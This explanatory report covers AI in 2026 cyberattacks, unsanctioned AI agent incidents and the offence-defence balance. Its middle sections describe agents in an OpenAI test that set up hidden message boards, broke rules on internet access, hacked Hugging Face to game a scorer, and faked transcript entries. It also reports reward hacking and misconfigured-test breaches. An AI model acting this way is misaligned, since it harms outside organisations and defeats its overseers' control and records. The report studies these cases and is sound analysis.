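Britain's NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools made them faster and more persistent at low cost but gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike similarly says in *What happened in Black October?* (Wilson, 2026) that AI has not produced new attack paths or exploits. The NCSC and the FBI don't really disagree, because a method that experts have used for years can still be new to a criminal who could not have carried it out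 alone.

### AI that belonged to the victims and defenders

The only AI tool the attackers are known to have used in the theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was Binance's own, though the theft is often listed among AI attacks. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers began in June by infecting an engineer's computer. Binance noticed and replaced the machine, but they had already learned about his role and colleagues. In September they posed as recruiters and tricked another employee into downloading a job assignment that contained malware. On 20 October they used that employee's computer and an internal AI tool to take over two more engineers' machines. One of these machines had access to the systems that approve transfers, and the attackers stole the money at the end of the month.

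The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) compares the $6.3 billion with the previous record of $1.5 billion, stolen from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Binance says it has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking unit. Kim Jong-un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

This account comes from Binance, which has an interest in making the attackers look formidable. If it is accurate, the fake interview helped them as much as the AI tool did. Still, an AI tool that can reach many employees' computers gives an intruder a quick route through the network, whatever the intruder's skill with AI.

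In the PHP crisis, researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in the programming language, which runs roughly 70% of websites. Either flaw could let an attacker take over a web server. The researchers told PHP's maintainers, who planned to release the patches on 21 October before revealing the details. Dan Lorenc, whose company helped test the patches, said his staff had found one of the flaws in a single evening by giving a frontier model a very basic request (thezvi, 2026).

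News of the fix got out more than six hours early. Many websites, including dozens of government sites, closed until they could install it, and the Internet Archive went offline after it came under attack. Amazon reported that attackers had been exploiting the flaws since 17 October, four days before the fix's planned release. Nobody has established whether those attackers also used AI to find the flaws. The discovery that led to the shutdowns was made using AI, but most of the known disruption came from owners closing their sites to protect them.

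### Freezers and water systems

On the night of 11 October, attackers took over the refrigeration controls of French supermarkets, at an estimated total of about 350 to more than 700 sites, and turned up the temperature. According to Freedom Bunker's *Britain Quietly Plugs Supermarket Freezer Hole After Hackers Cooked Fridges Across Europe* (2026), the attackers spoiled food worth tens of millions of euros, caused fires and targeted the refrigerators of blood banks. On 2 November, someone attacked shops in Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden in much the same way, in some cases setting freezers to 50°C.

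The Korea Times' *Caught cold* (2026) reports that Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, blamed the October attack on "basic security shortcomings". The controllers accepted logins from the open internet and had weak passwords. Many were old models, made by the Danish company Danfoss, that no longer received updates. Search services list such exposed equipment, so the attackers hardly needed AI to find it. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the attackers did not need sophisticated AI because they could use known weaknesses, such as default passwords printed in the manuals, according to Vesti.bg, which relays The Guardian.

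The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reports that experts saw no evidence of AI in the attacks. Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* reports only that investigators have not said whether AI played a part. Someone could have used AI to write the program that logged in to hundreds of shops in one night, but a competent programmer could have written it without AI in 2016, so AI would only have saved the attackers some work.

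France attributes the October attack to Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and calls it the first cyber operation on French soil aimed purely at sabotage. Iran rejects the accusation. France has not blamed Iran for the November attacks, and Britain has not attributed those on British companies. Two pro-Russian activist groups claimed responsibility but later deleted their channels. Cybernews, which reported the claims in *Russian hackers claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems*, could not verify them, and the researcher who reposted them suspected that the groups might be taking credit for someone else's attacks. Xavier Bellekens, who runs the security company Lupovis, thinks the internet providers that the attackers used point to Russia, but this is weak evidence because anyone can rent from such a provider.

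Shops had three weeks between the attacks to disconnect their equipment, but many did not. A security company counted nearly 5,000 Danfoss systems still exposed in the last week of October. The attack affected 23 shops in the Swedish chain ICA, all of which had connected their refrigeration outside the company's centrally managed network, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*.

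Britain suffered little harm, partly by luck. Its supermarkets mostly use controllers from a different maker, RDM. A security researcher found a serious flaw in those controllers in late October. Cybernews' *Covert operation saves tens of thousands of UK fridges from rogue hackers* describes how retailers and officials took thousands of controllers off the internet, some by hand. RDM disputes the comparison between its controllers and the equipment attacked on the continent.

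The attacks on American water companies in the summer also reached control systems. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja* lists them among the year's main incidents, and Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești* links attacks on the sector to Iran. Both relay the same Financial Times article, and neither reports that the attackers used AI. In November, Illinois disclosed an attempted attack on a dam, but nobody has publicly linked it to AI.

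A language model probably wrote the erasing program for the attack on a Polish manufacturer. That program was also destructive, but it targeted computers rather than physical equipment.

### The attack on Britain's benefits department

On 26 November the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected suspicious activity and took its online services down as a precaution. It later confirmed that someone had tried to gain unauthorised access. Payments continued, and the department had no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal information (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Several services were still offline two days later. As at Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the outage came from the victim's decision to shut systems down.

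On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) points out that the government has identified neither the tools nor the methods, and that his statement is not a completed forensic finding. Burnham also had a political reason to stress the connection, because he used the attack to argue for international rules on AI. He may well be right, since programs like ARTEX were so common by November that many ordinary attackers were probably using one. But knowing that the attackers used AI would tell us little about how much it helped them, or whether they would have failed without it.

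Freedom Bunker's *Britain’s Benefits System Goes Dark After Hackers Hit The Welfare Department* (2026) also says that a November attack on the European Commission, which leaked users' personal data, was AI-driven. The article does not say who determined that AI was behind it, and it misnames Britain's prime minister, so the claim needs better support.

### Outages that looked like attacks

Several large organisations lost important systems within a week in November, and many people assumed someone was attacking them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said that if the timing was a coincidence, it was the biggest in history. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said he saw no sign of a coordinated attack or of state involvement. The organisations' explanations differed from one another, but all were more mundane than an attack.

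Microsoft's email service failed for almost a day on 12 and 13 November, and some British hospital trusts had to switch to pen and paper. Microsoft blamed a faulty patch it had installed earlier in the year.

On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, halted departures across the country after its network failed. According to Infocity, the FAA blamed about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds for making its equipment unstable, and responded by switching off a feature in its routers. Digi24 instead attributes the airport failures to upgrades of outdated systems. Both accounts could be true if an upgrade had left the equipment unable to handle the traffic, but neither establishes this.

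Three days later a software error at Chase, the American bank, delayed transactions, including some transfers involving other banks. The bank reported no sign of a cyberattack. Around the same time, criminals claimed to have broken into its parent company, JPMorgan, but nobody has confirmed the claim or connected it to the outage. An internal network at the National Security Agency also failed on 17 November, which the agency attributed to planned maintenance.

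AI may still have contributed indirectly to the outages. White House officials attributed them to efforts to strengthen and modernise government and company systems. AI has helped defenders find so many flaws that software makers are issuing patches much faster, and a hurried patch can break the system it is meant to protect. Digi24 reports that Microsoft was making four times as many fixes per week as at the start of the year. The US vulnerability database had recorded more than 11,000 critical flaws in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 3,365 in all of 2025.

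This explanation fits some of the outages better than others. Microsoft blamed a patch, but the patch was from earlier in the year, and the company did not say that AI had found the flaw. Chase mentioned only a software error. The rush to patch could plausibly have made such failures more frequent, but showing that would require comparing these outages with the usual number, which none of these accounts does.

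### Was autumn 2026 exceptional?

The longest series of attack counts comes from Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms company Orange. It tracks cyber extortion, in which criminals steal data or lock a victim's computers and then demand money. It counted about 1,500 incidents in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and roughly 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Adevărul.

If the rest of 2026 continued at the same pace, the year would end with about 10,000 incidents, 41% more than in 2025. The count had already grown by an average of 36% a year since 2020, and for most of that time AI agents were not much use to criminals. Growth in the number of active groups, from 33 in 2020 to 114 in 2025, accounts for most of the increase between those years. AI could explain the slightly faster growth in 2026, but so could ordinary year-to-year variation.

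The counts don't show which of these explanations is right, because Orange doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Charl van der Walt, its head of security research, says that some of the 2026 incidents did not involve AI and that his team has seen none that AI ran from start to finish. The figures also leave out spying and sabotage, so they would not include GTG-1002 or the freezer attacks. AI might also change which attackers succeed, or how quickly they work, without much changing the number of victims.

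Recorded flaws have risen faster than recorded extortion. Google recorded 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. According to Vesti.bg, security expert Tal Be'ery says the surge in discovered flaws has not yet produced a matching surge in break-ins, and he suspects that criminals have trouble making money from the flaws. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who helped stop the WannaCry malware in 2017, offers the simpler explanation that most attackers won't spend time and money on a zero-day if they can get in free by tricking someone into giving up a password. He makes an exception for states, which keep their best tools in reserve.

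Close observers drew opposite conclusions from the autumn's events. The technology commentator Azeem Azhar called them a "Wuhan moment", after the Chinese city where Covid-19 first spread. According to Digi24's *Frigidere încinse, o alertă nucleară falsă și un jaf*, which relays The Guardian, he was referring to AI models uncovering flaws that attackers could use. On this view, the incidents so far matter mainly as an early sign of a threat that will grow very quickly.

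Ciaran Martin, who founded and formerly led the NCSC, disagrees. He sees the kind of wave of incidents that arrives every few years, and compares it with 2017, when WannaCry spread to more than 150 countries in May and NotPetya followed in June. He still takes the threat from AI seriously. His reasonable worst case is an attack with an AI component that escapes its makers' control and becomes a "turbo" version of those two.

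The damage recorded up to November supports Martin's view. The White House estimated that NotPetya alone cost more than $10 billion. The largest loss of autumn 2026 was the $6.3 billion taken from Binance, much of which the company has frozen or intercepted, and the freezer attacks cost tens of millions of euros. The extortion counts also don't yet show the sudden acceleration that Azhar's comparison implies. But early figures would look unremarkable at the start of an epidemic too, and criminals and spies in several countries were using ARTEX within about four months of its publication. Richard Horne, who now runs the NCSC, expects a huge rise in incidents and thinks it may already have begun.

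## What have AI agents done to real systems unasked?

In 2026 AI agents broke into companies, and at least one government website, that nobody had told them to attack. In most of the known cases, the agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. In the worst case OpenAI has found, about 700 of its agents took part in a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

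An unsanctioned action is anything an AI agent does that nobody authorised, for any reason, including a tester connecting the agent to the internet by mistake. "Rogue AI" here means only an AI system that persistently acts against the control of the people responsible for it. News reports often call both "rogue", which makes it hard to tell a badly set up test from a more serious incident.

### The test behind the Hugging Face attack

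In July OpenAI ran ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target program by exploiting one specified flaw. The instructions warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other. To measure the agents' full ability, it switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

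Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that the specified flaw can't be used to break into 30 to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, notes that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed when they later found a way to share information.

Signs of trouble had appeared in May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note in a shared store of software packages asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the store to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

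A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents took the store offline. OpenAI removed the vulnerability the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating.

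### The attack

On 8 July agents in the new tests set up another message board. By 13 July about 1,200 of them had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The agents divided up the work. One that had an unusually large budget for its task sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and some of those agents passed parts of their work on. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing but would give the group useful information.

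On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents started running commands on the company's servers. Within 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of machines. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. They also took some private data and submitted a change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never reached its products.

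Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the following day. By then agents had also taken over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

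### What the agents were trying to achieve

Early accounts said the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported this in July and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. OpenAI's August report also describes the agents as looking for solutions.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task. But they had inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would check transcripts of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They aimed to use transcripts of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, to help fool the scorer.

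The agents attacked Hugging Face to get around a check that OpenAI had not set up. They could have passed by submitting the text they already had.

The METR account seems more convincing on this point, because stolen solutions would have been of little use to agents that had already concluded their tasks were impossible. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. These were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also agreed on the scope of the inquiry in advance and could redact confidential material.

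According to both accounts, the agents wanted a passing score. They also knew they were breaking the rules. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because it might help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon took part. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

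At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% managed to fake entries, though the investigators found only small tests. The agents' stated purpose was always to deceive the scorer, not people, but the faked entries also appeared in the transcripts the investigators received. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The discrepancy matters because anyone investigating an agent relies on such records.

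### Why they did it

OpenAI attributes the attack to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its designers did not intend. The company found examples in the training of the internal research model that carried out most of the attack. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computers both became more common during training.

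OpenAI had also trained this model to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents through an official tool. The agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder or when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Training in teamwork may also explain why some of them sacrificed their own chances of passing, which reward hacking alone does not explain well.

This explanation is plausible, but outsiders have not tested it. METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, which could take months, should answer both questions and check whether the developer's remedies would work.

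OpenAI says its public products are much safer than the models in the test. When it later ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This is OpenAI's own preliminary result. Even a slight tendency could cause trouble when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

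On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the tests were misconfigured. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed at least four cases by mid-October.

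One of Meta's models, which the news site The Information identified as Muse Spark 1.1, broke into another company during a cybersecurity test and changed that company's internal systems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Meta blamed Irregular, the testing company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra, for giving the model internet access by mistake. Meta has not named the victim. Google also traced unauthorised access by one of its models to a misconfigured test.

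A wrong setting explains how these models could reach real computers, but not why they attacked them. If a tester tells an agent to break into a simulated network, the agent may reasonably assume that everything it can reach is part of the simulation. In that case the tester is mostly at fault. It would be more worrying if the agent had noticed that a target was real and carried on.

In AISI's own tests, agents also took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that 10 of 122 runs were affected, or about 8%. This rate is unusually useful because companies have mostly disclosed how many organisations their agents affected, but not how many runs went well. However, it applies only to agents doing cyber tests, and the rate in ordinary office work could be very different.

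### More cases since September

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching roughly 50 petabytes of its records for other incidents, and by early October it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). OpenAI said that some models had used internet access in unintended ways and that others, in retrospect, should have had tighter restrictions. Tom's Guide adds that agents bypassed access controls, used exposed credentials and turned public wiki pages into message boards that someone later had to clean up.

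OpenAI has also apologised after an agent hacked an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports California's allegation that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, but does not say whether these included Australia's.

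On 15 October CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, announced that AI agents under test had broken into Indian organisations and read confidential business records. The AI companies had reported this voluntarily, and CERT-In did not name them or the victims. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* notes that exposed credentials and overly broad cloud permissions made the access easier. None of the victims had noticed the intrusion.

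California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The state's complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. The figure of 80 doesn't show how serious each case was. It also isn't directly comparable with the 100 notifications, since a single loss of control could affect several organisations or none.

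### AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra

AISI has also used simulations to test whether agents will attack systems outside their task. In September it reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were off during the tests, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

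Astra's rate was more than four times GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Astra may not be four times as likely to try to exceed its instructions. AISI counted only completed attacks, and Astra is a much better hacker, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried and failed more often. The result still shows that a more capable model can do more harm when it strays from its task.

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

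### Sorting the cases by cause

The real incidents have three main causes, which can occur together. The first is a misconfigured test that gives an agent access it should not have. The second is an agent pursuing its task too broadly, using methods or targets the task did not call for. The third is an agent breaking a restriction it has recognised.

| Case | Misconfigured test | Over-broad pursuit of the task | Disregard of a known limit |
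|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Partly: many tasks were impossible | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| AISI's live tests | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| Indian organisations | Unclear | Yes, according to CERT-In | Unclear |
| OpenAI's other notifications | In some cases | Probably | Probably in some cases |
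| Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The last column has the most gaps because it depends on what the agent knew. Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct what an agent did from the victim's records, but they need its transcript to see whether it recognised a limit. Independent investigators have had large-scale access to the agents' reasoning in only one of these cases, the Hugging Face attack.

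### Were any of these cases rogue AI?

The Hugging Face attack fits the definition. The agents got past restrictions that OpenAI deliberately set, and they knew their actions were out of scope. They were also persistent. Although individual agents stopped when their runs ended, others could build on what they had done. After OpenAI closed one route to the internet in early July, agents in the next tests found another. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the attackers out, agents running a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store.

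It is also reasonable to use a stricter definition of "rogue" that covers only AI systems that pursue lasting goals of their own or resist shutdown. That definition would exclude this case. Nothing in either August report suggests that the agents had aims beyond passing the test, or that they tried to stop OpenAI from switching them off. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of those still running assumed that the service was down for maintenance and decided to wait. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

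The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases do not meet the definition on the published evidence. Testers had accidentally given those models internet access, and nobody has shown that the models were working against their developers' control. Too little is known about the Indian cases, the Medicare portal and most of the incidents in OpenAI's review to classify them.

### Did agents reach power, water or payment systems?

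None of the victims named so far runs a power grid, a waterworks or a payment network. The Medicare portal comes closest to critical infrastructure, which includes health care. NPR reports that California's lawsuit mentions power grids, hospitals and financial institutions as potential targets, not as places OpenAI's agents have already attacked.

This is only weak evidence that such systems have been spared. CERT-In has not said what kind of organisations the agents entered in India, and OpenAI's count of notifications doesn't show how many went to infrastructure operators. An operator might also not know that an agent had broken in. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but all of the Indian organisations learned of the break-in from an AI company.

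## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

AI probably helps a large software company that can fix its own products more than it helps its attackers. But when the target is a water utility that takes months to install an update, AI probably helps the attackers more.

The offence-defence balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is three to one. That ratio can change when both budgets grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that extra effort on both sides may help attackers at first and defenders later. They count better tools for finding flaws as extra effort, so the argument applies to AI.

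### Why more effort might help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe model a program that contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable zero-days is:

S = A × (N − D) / N

Neither A nor D can exceed N. The defender has missed a fraction (N − D) / N of all flaws.

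Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them equally hard. If each finds 10, the defender has missed 90% of the flaws, so nine of the attacker's 10 remain usable. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25 usable flaws. At 90 each, the attacker has nine again, and at 100 each, none. An attacker who works twice as hard has more usable flaws for most of the search, including 50 when the defender has found half of the flaws, but still has none once the defender has found them all.

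Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land invasions, where an attacker can break through the gaps in a thin defensive line but not through a dense one. They doubt that it holds for missile attacks on a ship, because no navy can fill the sky with interceptors. For the pattern to appear, it is enough that four conditions hold:

- A flaw that the defender has dealt with is useless to the attacker.
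- With enough effort, the defender can deal with every flaw.
- With less effort, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
- The attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it gets through at any point.

The gaps certainly exist in infrastructure, but the first two conditions are much more doubtful. In the model, a defender is protected from a flaw as soon as they find it, but a real operator is protected only after somebody writes a patch and the operator installs it. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws, but software makers add code all the time, and that code can contain new flaws. The model covers only flaws in software, so a defender who removed every one of them could still be breached through a default password or a fake job interview.

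The number of flaws people can find also depends on the tool they use. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox is very unlikely to have become ten times worse in two versions, so the newer model must have found flaws that the older one missed. A defender who has fixed everything today's best model can find is therefore safe only from attackers with that model or a weaker one, and may have to search again when a better one appears.

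Widely used software still seems to have many flaws left to find. In October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to scan the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the model produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary account full control of the machine. During the scan, other people fixed more than 100 further flaws of the same kind.

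AI could also change how often the two sides find the same flaws. Before AI, this seems to have been rare. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to know about any particular flaw a defender found, and a 2017 RAND study supported him, though not conclusively. If both sides use similar models, they will probably find more of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours defenders, because the flaws an attacker finds are more likely to be ones the defender has already fixed. The overlap doesn't help if the defender has found those flaws but not fixed them.

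### The case for attackers

Getting into one machine is rarely enough for an attacker, and every stage of an attack gives the defender a chance to notice. The common claim that a defender has to close every flaw while an attacker needs only one therefore exaggerates the attacker's advantage. The intruders at the Polish heating plant had to get through a wind farm's gateway and a grid company's mobile network before they reached a controller. If an attack has five stages and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds only about a third of the time.

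AI weakens this protection by making each stage cheaper to attempt. OpenAI's Linux scan cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per working exploit. Hackaday compares that cost per exploit with the $20,000 that a well-known hacking contest has paid for a single exploit of this type. A prize has to cover the researcher's profit as well as costs, so the true saving is smaller than the figures imply. The exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine, but an attacker who has got that far can now get an exploit for the next stage cheaply. On a network that nobody monitors, a failed attempt wastes little more than time.

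Running costs may favour attackers too. An attacker pays for a model only during an attack and can stop after the first success, while a defender has to monitor every important system all year. Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes. A criminal can profit from an agent that fails nine times in ten, but no water company could use a defensive agent that wrongly stopped a pump one time in ten. Attackers can therefore hand the whole job to AI sooner than defenders can.

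Full automation would matter most to organisations that have escaped attack because attacking them cost too much. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that a shortage of skilled attackers has protected these organisations better than their own security has. An attack makes financial sense when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of extracting $50,000 from a small company, an expected gain of $500. The attack would not be worth $5,000 of skilled labour, but it would be worth trying for $170, roughly what GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens cost for one run on AISI's hardest simulated network.

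Besides paying for tokens, criminals still have to negotiate ransoms, launder the money and avoid arrest. However, Murphy and Stone expect AI to make them harder to identify, because investigators rely partly on an attacker's habits and reused tools. The ARTEX and PaperCut campaigns, in which attackers tried hundreds of organisations at once, fit their prediction, but the counts of extortion victims do not yet show the surge it implies.

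### Organisations that are slow to update

Murphy and Stone call organisations with old software, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge". They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. If these organisations don't spend more on security, they may never reach the later stage Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, in which increased spending by both attackers and defenders favours defence.

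Being large doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used, and within days it had patched the systems it knew about, but it missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax did not notice until the end of July. By then they had taken records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax had not completed an accurate inventory of its computers, which an audit had recommended years earlier. The WannaCry malware of the same year also exploited a flaw that already had a patch, which Microsoft had released two months before.

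Some organisations have to wait for a patch even if they want to act quickly. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library. The fix was simple, but makers of industrial control systems and other equipment had built the library into their products. Each maker had to add the corrected version, test it and send out an update. Customers waited weeks for these updates, and those whose supplier had gone out of business never got one.

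Murphy and Stone accept that AI can help slow-moving organisations. A tool that lists every device on a network might have found Equifax's forgotten application. But someone has to fit such a tool to each company's unusual mixture of systems, and a company that already cannot staff its security team will struggle to do that. In 2025 they also thought that writing patches was not much of a bottleneck, because software makers had met the disclosure deadline for 96.9% of the zero-days found by Google's Project Zero team. Writing patches now seems to be more of a bottleneck for volunteer-run software.

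### The case for defenders

Defenders control their own systems. A software maker has the source code, can check a new version before releasing it, and can rewrite a part that keeps causing trouble, while an attacker usually has to work from the finished product. Having the source code is less of an advantage now that a model can work out in minutes what a compiled program does, and it was never an advantage with open-source software, which anyone can read. Operators also benefit less than makers. A power company, for example, generally has no source code for its controllers.

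Defenders can also get new models first. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 without releasing it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company invited about 150 more in June. In October it merged the scheme into a programme with three levels of access. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that operators of critical infrastructure can apply for the most basic level, which covers work such as incident response. The least restricted level is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet its members.

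Early access helps defenders only if attackers don't get it too. Anthropic tested its restrictions by giving Claude Opus 5.5 multi-stage hacking tasks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards blocked every attempt by an ordinary user and 46 of 50 attempts at the basic access level. At the middle level, meant for authorised attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50. These are the company's own results, and AISI got round the safeguards of every system it tested in 2025. Even perfect safeguards would delay attackers by only a few months, until an open-weight model caught up.

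The more hopeful argument is that AI could make it affordable to remove most serious flaws from important software, bringing it to the stage where further effort helps defenders. Companies that repair their own code provide some evidence for this. Anthropic says that in three weeks its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. IBM and Red Hat have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, and they adapt each fix to the older versions that companies still run, which spares customers a risky upgrade. However, Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the two companies have not named the libraries or said how severe the flaws were, and that anyone outside their programme has to wait for a public fix.

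Murphy and Stone expect AI eventually to reduce the number of flaws per line of new code, but they take no position on whether the total number of flaws will fall, since AI also lets people write more code. Most of the code in use today predates these tools, and infrastructure has a particularly large share of old code.

### Setting AI against AI

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested attack and defence directly by running 23 15-minute matches between two teams of AI agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Each team received an identical computer with security flaws. One agent on each team tried to break into the opponent's computer while another tried to protect its own. The table gives the results for the 46 team entries.

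| Outcome | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the opponent's computer | 28.3% |
| Defending agent patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Patched a flaw, kept services running and kept intruders out | 15.2% |

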